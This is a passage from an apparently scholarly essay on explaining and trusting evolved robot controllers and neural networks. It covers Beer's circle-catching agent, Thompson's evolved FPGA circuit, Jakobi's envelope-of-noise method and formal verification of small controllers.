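Other researchers doubt that ordinary networks are so disorganised. Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) suggests that their representations are easier to understand than people thought. Sheppard and colleagues cite this work and reply that interpretability research mostly describes representations without judging whether they are good. They accept that language models contain regular structures for things like colours and days of the week, and suggest that a model may be well organised on topics with plenty of training data and fractured on others. That seems plausible, but nobody can test it until there is a reliable way to measure fracture in a large model.

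### Gradient descent also finds many solutions

Degeneracy across networks isn't unique to evolution either. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four neuroscience-style tasks. They note that networks that perform similarly on the same task can have strikingly different internal solutions. They compare the networks' behaviour, activity dynamics and weights separately, because two networks can be alike at one level and different at another.

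The variety of solutions can begin with the random starting weights. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) traced the solutions of a network with only two neurons back to its starting weights. In larger networks, some differences became visible only when the researchers tested the networks outside their training conditions.

Some features do recur across training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to produce several rhythms. In most runs, the neurons behind the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent, while other parts of the solution varied. The researchers conclude that it takes several independent runs to tell a robust mechanism from an accident of one run, and this applies equally to evolved controllers.

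*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network for activity that resembled that of earlier networks. The new networks solved the same tasks, but stored information in activity that kept changing instead of settling into attractors. Some did better in difficult new conditions. Ordinary training therefore seems to favour certain solutions and miss others. Since these studies all used gradient descent, they don't show whether evolution produces more variety or less.

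### Superposition in language models

Networks trained by gradient descent also use single neurons for unrelated things. In language models, researchers often attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network can assign each feature a direction:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

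To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ignoring the negative ones gives the right answer. If the first two are present together, their readings are only ½ each. The scheme therefore works well when the features rarely occur together. However, the first neuron responds to all three features, so no single label fits it.

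The example suggests that superposition can occur without fractured and entangled circuits, although Kumar and colleagues think it is probably a consequence of them. Its arrangement of three features in two neurons has the lowest possible average overlap, yet the first neuron still has three meanings. A shortage of neurons is enough to cause this, and the same shortage forced Candadai and Izquierdo's agent to use both of its interneurons for both tasks. Sheppard and colleagues don't assume that neurons with several meanings are a sign of fracture.

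Finding the right directions wouldn't make a language model completely readable. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how such models work, the weights between features can be in superposition too. Some of the resulting links are useless or even harmful to the model, like one of the inputs in the Space Invaders network.

Developers can reduce the problem by forcing most weights to be zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that this made models easier to interpret but less capable when the total number of weights was held fixed.

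## What counts as explaining an evolved controller

Tidier wiring makes a network easier to study, but researchers still have to decide when they have explained it. Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation must contain. Evolved agents are good test cases for their views because researchers can record everything in them and rerun any trial.

### Parts, jobs and organisation

On one widely held view, explaining a behaviour means describing the parts of the mechanism that produces it, what each part does and how they are organised. Zednik (2011) recounts in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* that William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two ways to look for a mechanism. Structural decomposition breaks the system into simpler parts, and functional decomposition breaks the behaviour into simpler operations. Ideally, researchers can then assign each operation to a part.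 The philosopher Carl Craver adds that these must be working parts, which contribute to the behaviour. C1's unit 0 would fail this test because it sends no signals.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), claim only that many explanations in the life sciences take this form. Some evolved controllers can also be explained this way, such as the one by Calabretta and colleagues, in which two modules for the left wheel take turns depending on whether the gripper is full.

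Dividing a controller into operations can go wrong if we start from an observer's description. Anyone who split Nolfi's cylinder task into "find" and "carry" would have looked for two modules that weren't there. Nolfi avoided this by mapping what the actual modules responded to before naming them. Gessell and De Brigard (2018) raise a similar worry about brains in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. Dividing mental abilities into ever simpler tasks may give a hierarchy that doesn't match the one we get by starting from neurons.

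Researchers can decompose a network into operations that share neurons, provided that they can still tell the operations apart. Zednik's example is a network that Jeffrey Elman trained in 1991 to predict the next word in a sentence. Elman identified operations such as telling singular from plural, although each one involved the whole hidden layer.

### When every part keeps changing the others

Sometimes even the operations are hard to separate. In his 1997 book *Being There*, the philosopher Andy Clark used the term continuous reciprocal causation for systems whose parts all affect one another at the same time. His example is an improvising jazz trio, where each player responds to the others while influencing them. Shores (2013), in *Continuous Reciprocal Causation*, summarises the argument that analysing such a system as a set of insulated parts is a mistake.

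Two units are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose unit Y receives a constant input of 1 plus $b$ times the activity of unit X, and X receives $a$ times the activity of Y. They settle where

$$x = a\,y, \qquad y = 1 + b\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \frac{1}{1-ab}.$$

With $a = b = 0.8$, Y settles at 2.78. Without X it would settle at 1, so X seems to contribute 1.78. Halving the link from Y to X reduces that contribution to 0.47, even though X and its link to Y haven't changed, so the contribution depends on X and Y together.

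Wheeler (2005) sees a threat to explanation when the contributions of a system's parts are "massively context-sensitive and variable over time", and connects the problem with evolutionary robotics. A fitness function that scores only behaviour does nothing to limit how much a part's contribution depends on context or changes over time.

The robot's surroundings can be part of the loop as well. Nolfi, in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, describes a small wheeled robot that evolved to find a cylinder in a walled arena and stay near it. Its infrared readings near walls and near cylinders largely overlap. Even so, in every run of the experiment, evolution found a solution that amounts to four rules:

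- If the sensors on the right are active, turn left.
- If the sensors on the left are active, turn right.
- If the front sensors are active, move back.
- If the front sensors are inactive, move forward.

Near a cylinder, a left turn changes the robot's view so that the robot next turns right, then left again, and stays where it is. Near a wall, a left turn leads to another left turn, until the robot faces away and leaves. Each rule has a clear function, but the ability to distinguish walls from cylinders depends on the rules, the robot's body and the object's shape together, not on any single rule.

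Nolfi concludes that an observer could hardly predict the behaviour from a complete description of the rules, the body and the arena. That is probably true if the observer hasn't run a simulation, especially since small differences in how sharply the robot turns can ruin the strategy. But the behaviour is easy to explain once we've seen it. Similarly, the equations for the two units explain the pair completely, even though they don't assign separate contributions to X and Y.

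Clark thinks ordinary explanation can still work despite mutual influence, and in *Twisted Tales* calls the threat from causal complexity "more apparent than real". In *Genic representation*, Wheeler and Clark defend a role for inner representations in explaining behaviour by comparing neural states to genes, which affect an organism's form only together with many other factors.

### Beer's agent, from behaviour to neurons

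A dynamical explanation describes how a system's state changes over time, using ideas such as attractors and transients. Beer applied this approach in unusual depth to the agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent moves sideways and senses objects with seven rays, like Candadai and Izquierdo's. Its seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which drive two motor neurons. The agent and the circles are 30 units wide, and the diamonds are 42.4. Half of Beer's fourteen searches produced agents that scored above 90%, and the best agent averaged 97% over 10,000 random trials.

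This agent first centres itself under the object and then sweeps from side to side beneath it. Finally, it either settles there or moves away.

Beer began with experiments like those psychologists do on perception. Adding a corner to either side of a circle made the agent avoid it, whereas a corner pointing at the agent made little difference. The agent was mainly responding to width, and switched from catching objects to avoiding them at a width of about 33 units. Oddly, it also caught some objects about 40 units wide, which are nearly diamonds. Beer then changed circles into diamonds, and diamonds into circles, in mid-fall. Whether the agent caught the object depended on the exact moment of the change, and the outcome went back and forth until late in the fall, so there was no single moment of decision.

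**The whole system.** To explain these results, Beer treated the agent and the object as one system. Let $x$ be the object's sideways position relative to the agent, $y$ its height above the agent, and $o_{13}$ and $o_{14}$ the outputs of the motor neurons. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 5\,(o_{13} - o_{14}), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -3.$$

The rays' readings depend on $x$ and $y$, so the neurons and $x$ affect each other. The system has sixteen equations, one for each of the fourteen neurons and one each for $x$ and $y$.

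Beer plotted only $x$, $y$ and the output of interneuron 9, because people can't picture sixteen dimensions. The paths formed two bundles, one for objects that started on the left and one for those that started on the right, and the bundles crossed as the agent swept back and forth. For circles, they crossed three times and then merged with the agent directly below the object, in position to catch it. For wider objects, the pattern shifted earlier in the fall, so the bundles separated instead of merging. The odd catches at about 40 units happened because the bundles had shifted so far that they merged at their third crossing.

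If that was right, even wider objects should make the bundles merge at the second crossing, and then at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide. The agent caught some that were between about 48 and 54 units wide, and catches increased again from about 59 units. The agent had never encountered objects this wide during evolution, so these results are strong evidence that Beer had found the pattern behind the behaviour.

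**The agent and its surroundings.** The bundles show what happens but not what causes it. Beer therefore held the object still at each possible position and calculated the sideways speed the agent would eventually settle into. On the resulting map, the agent moves towards the object in some regions, away from it in others, and stops in a central one. In a real trial, the neurons lag behind their changing input, so the agent overshoots the middle and turns back, which produces the sweeps. When the interneurons responded faster, the agent became much worse at telling the objects apart.

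The central region traps the agent under circles. It begins where the object covers the middle five rays, because inhibition then outweighs excitation in the interneurons. For a diamond of width $w$, and rays five degrees apart, the top of this region is at a height of

$$y = \frac{w}{2\tan 10^\circ} \approx 2.8\,w.$$

That is 85 units for a width of 30 and 120 for a width of 42.4. The surrounding regions, where the agent moves away, grow too, and they push it away from an ordinary diamond before it can settle. Beer used this relationship to calculate fairly accurately the widths at which the extra catches should begin.

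Four of the five interneurons produce most of this map. Removing the other one, interneuron 10, hardly affected diamond avoidance but reduced circle catches from 95% to 89%. On the agent's last sweep under a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active and inhibits interneuron 9, which has been driving the sweep. Beer predicted that cutting the link from 12 to 9 at that moment would make the agent sweep past the circle. The agent did so, and then avoided the circle as if it were a diamond.

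This test is more specific than an ordinary knockout because it supports a claim about what one link does at one point in the behaviour. The account still covers only one agent, and Beer notes that nobody had yet compared that agent with others evolved for the same task.

### Can equations describe a mechanism?

According to Zednik, philosophers often took dynamical explanations to work like laws of nature, predicting behaviour without describing parts. Their standard example is a model of two index fingers wagging from side to side, by Haken, Kelso and Bunz. At low speed, people can move their fingers either in parallel, like windscreen wipers, or as mirror images. At high speed, the parallel pattern breaks down and the fingers switch to the mirrored one. If $\phi$ is the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles, the model is

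$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi.$$

Mirrored movement corresponds to $\phi = 0$ and parallel movement to $\phi = 180^\circ$. Near $180^\circ$, a small deviation grows at the rate $a - 4b$, so the parallel pattern is stable only if $b/a$ is above ¼. This ratio falls as the fingers speed up. Near zero, the rate is $-a - 4b$, which is always negative, so the mirrored pattern stays stable at any speed.

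The finger model predicts the switch without representing any muscles or neurons. Craver objects that such a model summarises a behaviour but doesn't show why the relationship it describes holds or when it would fail. Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this objection into a requirement that the variables of an explanatory model correspond to parts of the mechanism or to their properties and activities, and that the mathematical relationships correspond to causal ones. Meyer (2018), in *The Nonmechanistic Option*, replies that the finger model does explain, because it supports claims about what would happen if someone intervened.

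Zednik argues that Beer's equations, unlike the finger model, describe a mechanism with two parts: the agent, including its nervous system, and the environment. The agent turns sensor readings into movement, which the environment turns into new readings. Beer's map and paths show how the two parts interact, and the neurons then explain how the agent produces movement from the readings. On Craver's account, a mechanism includes everything relevant to the behaviour, so it may extend beyond the agent. Zednik concludes that continuous reciprocal causation doesn't rule out mechanistic explanation.

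Beer's study supports this conclusion, since Beer also says that going beyond description requires taking the system apart. But part of the analysis may not carry over to other networks. Beer calculated a map for each of the four interneurons, and the sum of these maps closely matched the map for the whole agent. The match could only be approximate, because a neuron's response to two inputs together isn't the sum of its responses to each. Where neurons interact more strongly, the sum might be far off. Zednik accepts that it's unclear how well Beer's methods would work for larger systems.

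Kaplan and Craver's requirement is easy to meet for a simulated agent, perhaps too easy. Beer's sixteen equations correspond perfectly to the agent and its task because the simulation consists of them. But someone who had only the equations and the evolved weights wouldn't know why the agent catches circles. To explain this, Beer had to find the few quantities that mattered, such as the height at which the trap begins. An explanation therefore has to map onto the right system and also show the reader which details to ignore.

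### Does the agent represent circles?

People often explain behaviour by what an agent believes or represents. Beer looked for such representations and found no neuron or combination of neurons that stood for "circle" or for the object's width. The interneurons were active several times in trials of both kinds, and their activity made sense only in terms of how it shaped the agent's movement.

Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, praises Beer's analysis but doubts that it will be enough for more complex agents. A child playing the same task as a video game might make a wrong move and know at once that it was wrong. To explain that, we'd have to separate the child's judgement from the child's actions. Beer's agent has no judgement apart from its movements. Clark suspects that systems that really know the difference between circles and diamonds have inner states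 that represent it.

Some evolved controllers have simple states of this kind. Nolfi describes a robot that drives laps of a small maze and has to signal when it returns to where it once found a black disk. Its two internal neurons cycle repeatedly through states that differ from place to place, so a reader could work out the robot's location from those states. In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin argue from their own simulations that evolved representations must carry information about the environment and have a structure that matches it in the right way.

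Whether labels like "knows where it is" are useful therefore depends on the controller. Even in the maze robot, they don't explain how the cycle arises. The internal state drifts slowly towards a different resting point for each kind of sensor reading, and the reading always changes before the state gets there. The state therefore preserves some information about which readings came before and how long they lasted.

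### Explaining a network by its history

None of these accounts explains how the controller evolved. In the Space Invaders network, an input harmed performance unless another connection cancelled it. Recordings can show what the pair does now, but only a record of the network's ancestors could show which of the two evolved first and whether the input was ever useful.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research needs more explanations of this kind, because most interpretability work asks what a finished model computes and neglects why training produced those computations. One example is neurons that respond selectively to a single class of input, which once seemed a promising way to understand networks but turned out to harm performance. A later study explained that they were left over from an early stage of training. Someone who inspected only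 the finished network might have taken them for its most important parts.

Researchers can also use history to test causes. One study that Biderman and colleagues cite found that language models suddenly developed an internal structure for syntax, and that their grammar improved soon afterwards. The researchers then changed when the structure appeared in training and confirmed that the structure led to the improvement.

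Such tests are at least as practical in evolution. Calabretta and colleagues undid one mutation in an ancestor, and performance fell. Researchers could also restart a search many times from the same stored ancestor, with different random mutations. If the same part kept evolving, it would be more than an accident of one lineage. Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues did something similar when they evolved 100 populations from one hand-written motion detector.

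Biderman and colleagues suggest judging progress by whether researchers can predict what training will produce, intervene during training, and eventually design it to give the properties they want. The connection-cost experiments made some progress towards design, since changing what selection favoured made the networks more modular.

Some researchers think networks are too complex, or training too random, for useful theories of this kind. Biderman and colleagues answer that a theory can be statistical, and that researchers already predict some results of training from a model's size and computing budget. They also point out that an account of the training process applies to every network the process produces, whereas dissecting a network explains only that one. This also helps with evolved controllers, since different runs often produce different circuits.

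A controller's evolutionary history can't replace an account of how it works. Two identical networks in identical bodies would behave the same way even if one had evolved over a thousand generations and an engineer had copied the other by hand.

### Several explanations for one network

Even when researchers know exactly how a network is wired and how it behaves, more than one explanation may fit. Suppose a robot should turn if exactly one of its two bumpers is pressed. Unit $h_1$ is active if at least one bumper is pressed, unit $h_2$ is active if both are, and the robot turns when $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ isn't.

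| Bumpers pressed | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | no |
| one | 1 | 0 | yes |
| both | 1 | 1 | no |

One reader might call $h_1$ a contact detector and $h_2$ a veto. Another might say that the two units count the pressed bumpers and that the robot turns if the count is odd. Both descriptions fit every row. They also predict the same results for knockouts. Without $h_2$, the robot turns at any contact, either because the veto is gone or because the counter can't count past one. Their predictions would differ for three pressed bumpers, but the robot has only two, so nothing in the network determines which description is correct.

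Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is a general problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that a circuit can fit several high-level explanations, and an explanation can fit several circuits. The problem arises whether researchers start with a proposed explanation and look for it in the network, or start with a circuit and try to interpret it.

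Sun and Toneva therefore ask the narrower question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

1. Make a variant of each network by changing only parts that play no role in the task. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. For each network, check whether its internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. Count one point each time its own variant is at least as close.
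3. Repeat this $n$ times, add up the points to get $s$, and calculate

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

Each round gives up to two points. If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant in about half of the comparisons, which gives an average of one point per round and a congruity of 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, every round gives two points and the congruity is 0.

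To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They turned each program into 100 different networks. Congruity was high between networks from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks from different sorting programs, and only 0.01 between networks from sorting and counting programs. Congruity therefore reflected broad similarity in method as well as exact matches.

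They also compared language models on a task where the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. If a large model shares an interpretation with a small one, researchers may only need to study the small one.

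A similar test for evolved controllers could show whether findings from one run apply to another, even if the neurons' labels don't. The test would need some changes, because Sun and Toneva give both networks the same inputs, while a robot's movements determine what it sees next. C1 and C2 also have eyes that point in different directions. Playing the same recorded readings to both networks would cut the loop between movement and vision that both controllers depend on. If each robot drove itself instead, differences in activity might reflect only differences in what the robots saw.

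The first step, making the variants, would also be risky because researchers have to know which parts play no role in the task, and in an evolved network a part that looks idle may be a backup.

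## What trust in an evolved controller can rest on

People can reasonably rely on a controller they can't fully explain if they have other evidence that it will work. Much of this evidence comes from how people made the controller if they built it by hand, but most of it has to come from tests if the controller evolved.

### Specification, review and repair

An engineer who builds a controller by hand can write down what each part should do and under what conditions, so a reviewer can check the parts one at a time. This works only because engineers limit how the parts affect one another. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes the usual strategy of breaking a system into parts that people can understand individually, restricting the interactions between them, and repeating this at higher levels. If something goes wrong, the engineer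 can look for the faulty part and fix it.

An evolved controller's fitness function scores only the whole robot's behaviour in particular trials, so a reviewer checking unit 2 of C1 has no statement of what that unit should do.

Hand-built controllers can depend on unstated conditions too. Brooks's robot overshot partly because nobody had calibrated its sonars. But an engineer who chooses a sonar usually knows it needs calibrating, whereas an evolved controller can depend on conditions nobody has thought about.

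### The shape of the arena

C1 and C2 evolved in an arena of fixed size. Cliff and colleagues concluded that both therefore depended on the ratio of the wall's height $h$ to the floor's diameter $D$. If we ignore the height of the robot's eyes, the top of the wall appears from the centre at an angle $\alpha$ above the horizontal, where

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{2h}{D}.$$

Doubling both $h$ and $D$ leaves this angle unchanged. But if the wall is a fifth as high as the arena is wide, halving its height lowers the angle from 21.8 to 11.3 degrees. The robot then sees less black and more white, which matters because both controllers steer by brightness. The ratio of wall height to arena width doesn't appear in the fitness function or the wiring diagrams.

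The group planned to vary the arena's dimensions between tests so that evolution would produce controllers that worked in any circular arena. Later tests showed that C2, at least, already worked with walls of other heights. Wall height was worth testing, as reading the network had suggested, but C2 depended on it less than that reading implied.

### A circuit that depended on its own chip

Thompson's circuit is an unusually clear example of evolution exploiting unstated conditions, though it isn't a robot controller. Thompson evolved it directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells a computer can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, configured by 1,800 bits. It had no clock, and its cells respond within nanoseconds,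 about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

Each candidate heard five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. Its fitness was

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|,$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the bursts of the two tones. Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. With 50 candidates per generation, the run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit's output looked perfect from about generation 4,100.

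To find the working part, Thompson froze the outputs of as many cells as he could, holding each at a constant value, without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to remain active. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. In one corner of the chip, freezing a single cell had an effect too small for the automatic test to detect, but the effect was noticeable when he froze all the cells there. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the occasional errors.

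The chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C during evolution, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Its output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer steady at 43.0 °C, nor was its output for the 1 kHz tone at 23.5 °C. When Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

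Later analysis explained much of the circuit but not its timing. While the input is high, the feedback loops settle into fixed states within about 20 nanoseconds, and the circuit then seems completely inactive. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, the output correctly shows whether the pulse lasted 50 or 500 microseconds. Something in the chip must store this information, perhaps a slowly changing electric charge, but the analysts couldn't identify it. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked. The unconnected cells lay beside or along the paths of signals whose delays were critical. Anyone with only the logic diagram would probably have concluded that the circuit couldn't do its task.

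More recently, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, compared evolved and hand-made circuits on several chips of the same model. A hand-made oscillator ran on all four chips they loaded it onto, at frequencies between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They then moved an evolved oscillator from the chip it had evolved on to three others. It produced no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, though the circuit recovered when it cooled.

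The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hand-made oscillator didn't have to hit a particular frequency, and the evolved one wasn't very steady even on its own chip. Still, the hand-made circuit kept oscillating on every chip, and its simple design gives reason to expect that. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a successful repeat of the tone experiment on a modern chip, so Thompson's result wasn't just a peculiarity of 1990s hardware.

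### Repairing an evolved controller

Functional overlap makes it harder to change one behaviour without affecting another. In the cylinder-clearing robot with duplicated modules, the same change to a weight helped in one copy and did harm in the other, so a single module for both searching and carrying would have needed a compromise. In the agent that catches circles and balances a pole, any change to an interneuron could affect both tasks, so anyone who repairs one needs to know about the other and test it again.

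Degeneracy, where different circuits can do the same job, protects a controller from damage but can also hide the damage. Suppose two different circuits can each run a motor, and each has a 1% chance per month of failing, independently of the other. If an engineer checks both every month and repairs any fault, the motor has about a 0.6% chance of stopping within five years. If nobody notices the first failure, the chance is about 20%, because each circuit has a 45% chance of failing in that time. An engineer who builds in a backup can add an alarm that goes off when the backup takes over. In an evolved network, people first have to discover that the backup exists, and knocking out one component at a time can fail to reveal it.

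Designers can also deliberately evolve a system to tolerate faults. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson proposes including fault tolerance in the task, so that selection favours systems that tolerate faults without conventional spare parts. The fitness test then has to include the faults that matter.

In the evolved digital circuits of *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* (2017), robustness came largely from having few working gates rather than from backups. Across 600 circuits, robustness and complexity had a correlation of −0.90. If only 20 of 400 gates matter, a random fault misses them 95% of the time, but a fault that hits one of them could still make the circuit fail. Average robustness is therefore a poor guide to how a controller copes with its worst single fault.

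Engineers can also repair an evolved controller by evolving it further, as Thompson did after moving the circuit. The 100 extra generations took about seven hours, at five seconds per candidate. Thompson didn't have to locate the problem, but an explanation of the old circuit might not apply to the new one.

### Varying what the controller should ignore

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, tried to stop controllers from developing unwanted dependencies in the first place. The aim was to evolve them in a crude, fast simulation and still have them work on a real robot. The method has three steps:

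1. Choose a small set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, and model them.
2. Vary everything else in the simulation at random from trial to trial, so that a controller that relies on it will sometimes fail.
3. Vary the modelled interactions slightly as well, so that the controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

The variation has to happen between trials. If every trial contains the same extra noise, a controller can learn to use the noise, as C1 and C2 did. Jakobi cites earlier controllers that evolved with more noise than the real robot had and failed on the real robot.

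In the first experiment, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. Instead of modelling the junction, the simulation moved the robot from the end of the first corridor into the middle of a second one. This left a wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the simulated readings from that stretch of wall were sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. Evolution took about four hours and covered the equivalent of 17 months of driving. The real robot then succeeded in all 60 trials, including 20 in an 11-centimetre corridor, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 centimetres.

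The second experiment used the Sussex gantry robot, which had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square. Controllers evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable in suitable light but failed completely when lamps above the arena flashed on and off at different rates. Jakobi's simulation relied only on black walls giving readings from 0 to 13 and white shapes giving 14 or 15. It changed how the readings varied within those ranges from trial to trial. Under the flashing lamps, the controller evolved in this simulation succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi's body was blocking some of the light.

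Some of this improvement may have come from changing the type of network. Jakobi first tried the earlier type in the new simulation, but no reliable controller evolved. Even so, the result shows that people can make a controller robust to a difficult condition without first understanding its circuit.

The method gives people a list of things the controller probably ignores, which is part of what they would want to learn from reading the controller. The list is only as good as the simulation. If a real sensor returns anything from 0 to 13 but the simulated one always returns 7, a controller can come to rely on the 7. Jakobi says finding such accidental regularities is the hardest part. Too much variation can also prevent any reliable controller from evolving.

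Testing on real equipment can vary conditions that nobody has identified. Thompson suggested testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips would differ in their signal delays and in other ways the experimenter might not know about. No simulation could include those unknown differences, but ten chips are still only a sample.

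### Proving what a small network will do

Formal verification tries to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a given range. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which each problem specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The software has to prove that the condition holds throughout the range or find an input that breaks it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

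A simple way to try to prove limits on a controller's output is to calculate the range of each neuron's activity in turn. Suppose two neurons both pass on a signal $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but if we keep only each neuron's range, the output could be anything from −1 to 1. Dividing the range of $x$ into $n$ equal pieces narrows the result to between $-1/n$ and $1/n$, so proving that the output stays within 0.1 of 0 requires ten pieces. With six inputs, dividing each range into ten pieces would give a million combinations to check.

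Modern tools also track how neurons' activities are related, so they would solve this example immediately. They still have to approximate curved functions such as $\sigma$, and the approximation errors can add up. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) note in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

For a controller, the proof also has to include the machine it steers, since each command changes the next input. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report on a competition for such problems, in which five tools attempted 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap between the cars must never be smaller than

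$$D_{\text{safe}} = 10 + 1.4\,v,$$

where $v$ is the speed of the following car. That car starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2, so the required gap is initially about 52, and the actual gap is between 79 and 100. A successful proof would cover every combination of starting values in the stated ranges, which no number of trials can do. But it wouldn't cover a car that starts at a speed of 35.

Another benchmark, a simple model of a car, uses a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, so C1's fifteen units are few enough for the tools to handle. Their memory is the difficulty, because all the controllers in the 2025 competition were feedforward networks, whose output depends only on the current input. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the next edition again featured feedforward controllers. Kaulen and colleagues describe three tools that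 can handle recurrent networks, but the competition they cover tests networks on their own, without a machine to control.

One way to verify a recurrent network is to treat each update as another layer. C1 runs for 100 time steps with at least 40 updates in each, so its fifteen units become at least 60,000. The cruise controller acts 50 times in five seconds, which gives only 5,000 units, and it carries no internal state from one action to the next. One could instead combine a continuous-time recurrent network's equations with the machine's, since both describe rates of change. Beer's agent and its falling object would then need sixteen equations, compared with four for the cart-on-a-spring benchmark. This seems feasible in principle, but small errors could grow quickly near the points where the agent switches between catching and avoiding.

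The noise in the Sussex networks creates a separate problem, because a worst-case proof has to hold for every possible sequence of noise, including one that is always zero. Without noise, C1 and C2 sometimes stopped, so a guarantee that C1 always reaches the centre would be false, even though it usually does. A more suitable goal would be to prove that C1 succeeds with a certain probability.

Any such proof applies to the equations, so it's only as reliable as their match to the real system. The equations for the benchmark controllers describe quantities such as position and speed. Equations for C1 would also have to describe how bright the arena looks from every position. Nobody had an adequate model of Thompson's chip, so a correct proof about its logic diagram could still have been wrong about the chip.

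### Evolving something easier to read

Researchers can evolve a decision tree, a formula or a computer program instead of explaining a network afterwards. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the front sensor reads more than 0.6, and each final branch gives a command. We can check that the robot never drives forward when that reading is above 0.6 by looking only at the branches that such a reading can reach. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that formal verification methods exist for decision trees as well as for neural networks.

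The cost in performance depends on how well the form suits the task. The Braitenberg vehicle's rate of turning is proportional to $s_R - s_L$, the difference between its two light readings. A tree that tests one sensor at a time divides the possible readings into rectangles and gives the same command throughout each one. If the readings run from 0 to 1 and the rectangles are squares with sides of length $\varepsilon$, the difference can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, and the tree needs

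$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

final branches. An error of 0.1 takes 100 branches, and an error of 0.01 takes 10,000. A small tree would steer jerkily, and a large one would be hard to read, whereas the formula is exact and fits on one line. For a task with a few clear cases, the tree might be the better choice.

A readable program can perform at least as well as a network. On the climbing and descending task, the hand-written program needed only two rules, while none of the evolved networks of eleven neurons learned the behaviour. But a person wrote that program, and evolution can add clutter to programs, as it did to the hand-written motion detector. A penalty on length would help, and people can often simplify a formula with ordinary algebra.

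Language models can also replace mutation by rewriting a program's code, and a fitness function can then select among the versions. The resulting code may have helpful names and comments, but changing a comment doesn't change what the program does, so a score based on behaviour can't favour an accurate comment over a misleading one. A variable called `wall_ahead` might respond to something else, as the unit labelled for C1's front right whisker responded to light. Readers still have to check the names and comments against what the code does.

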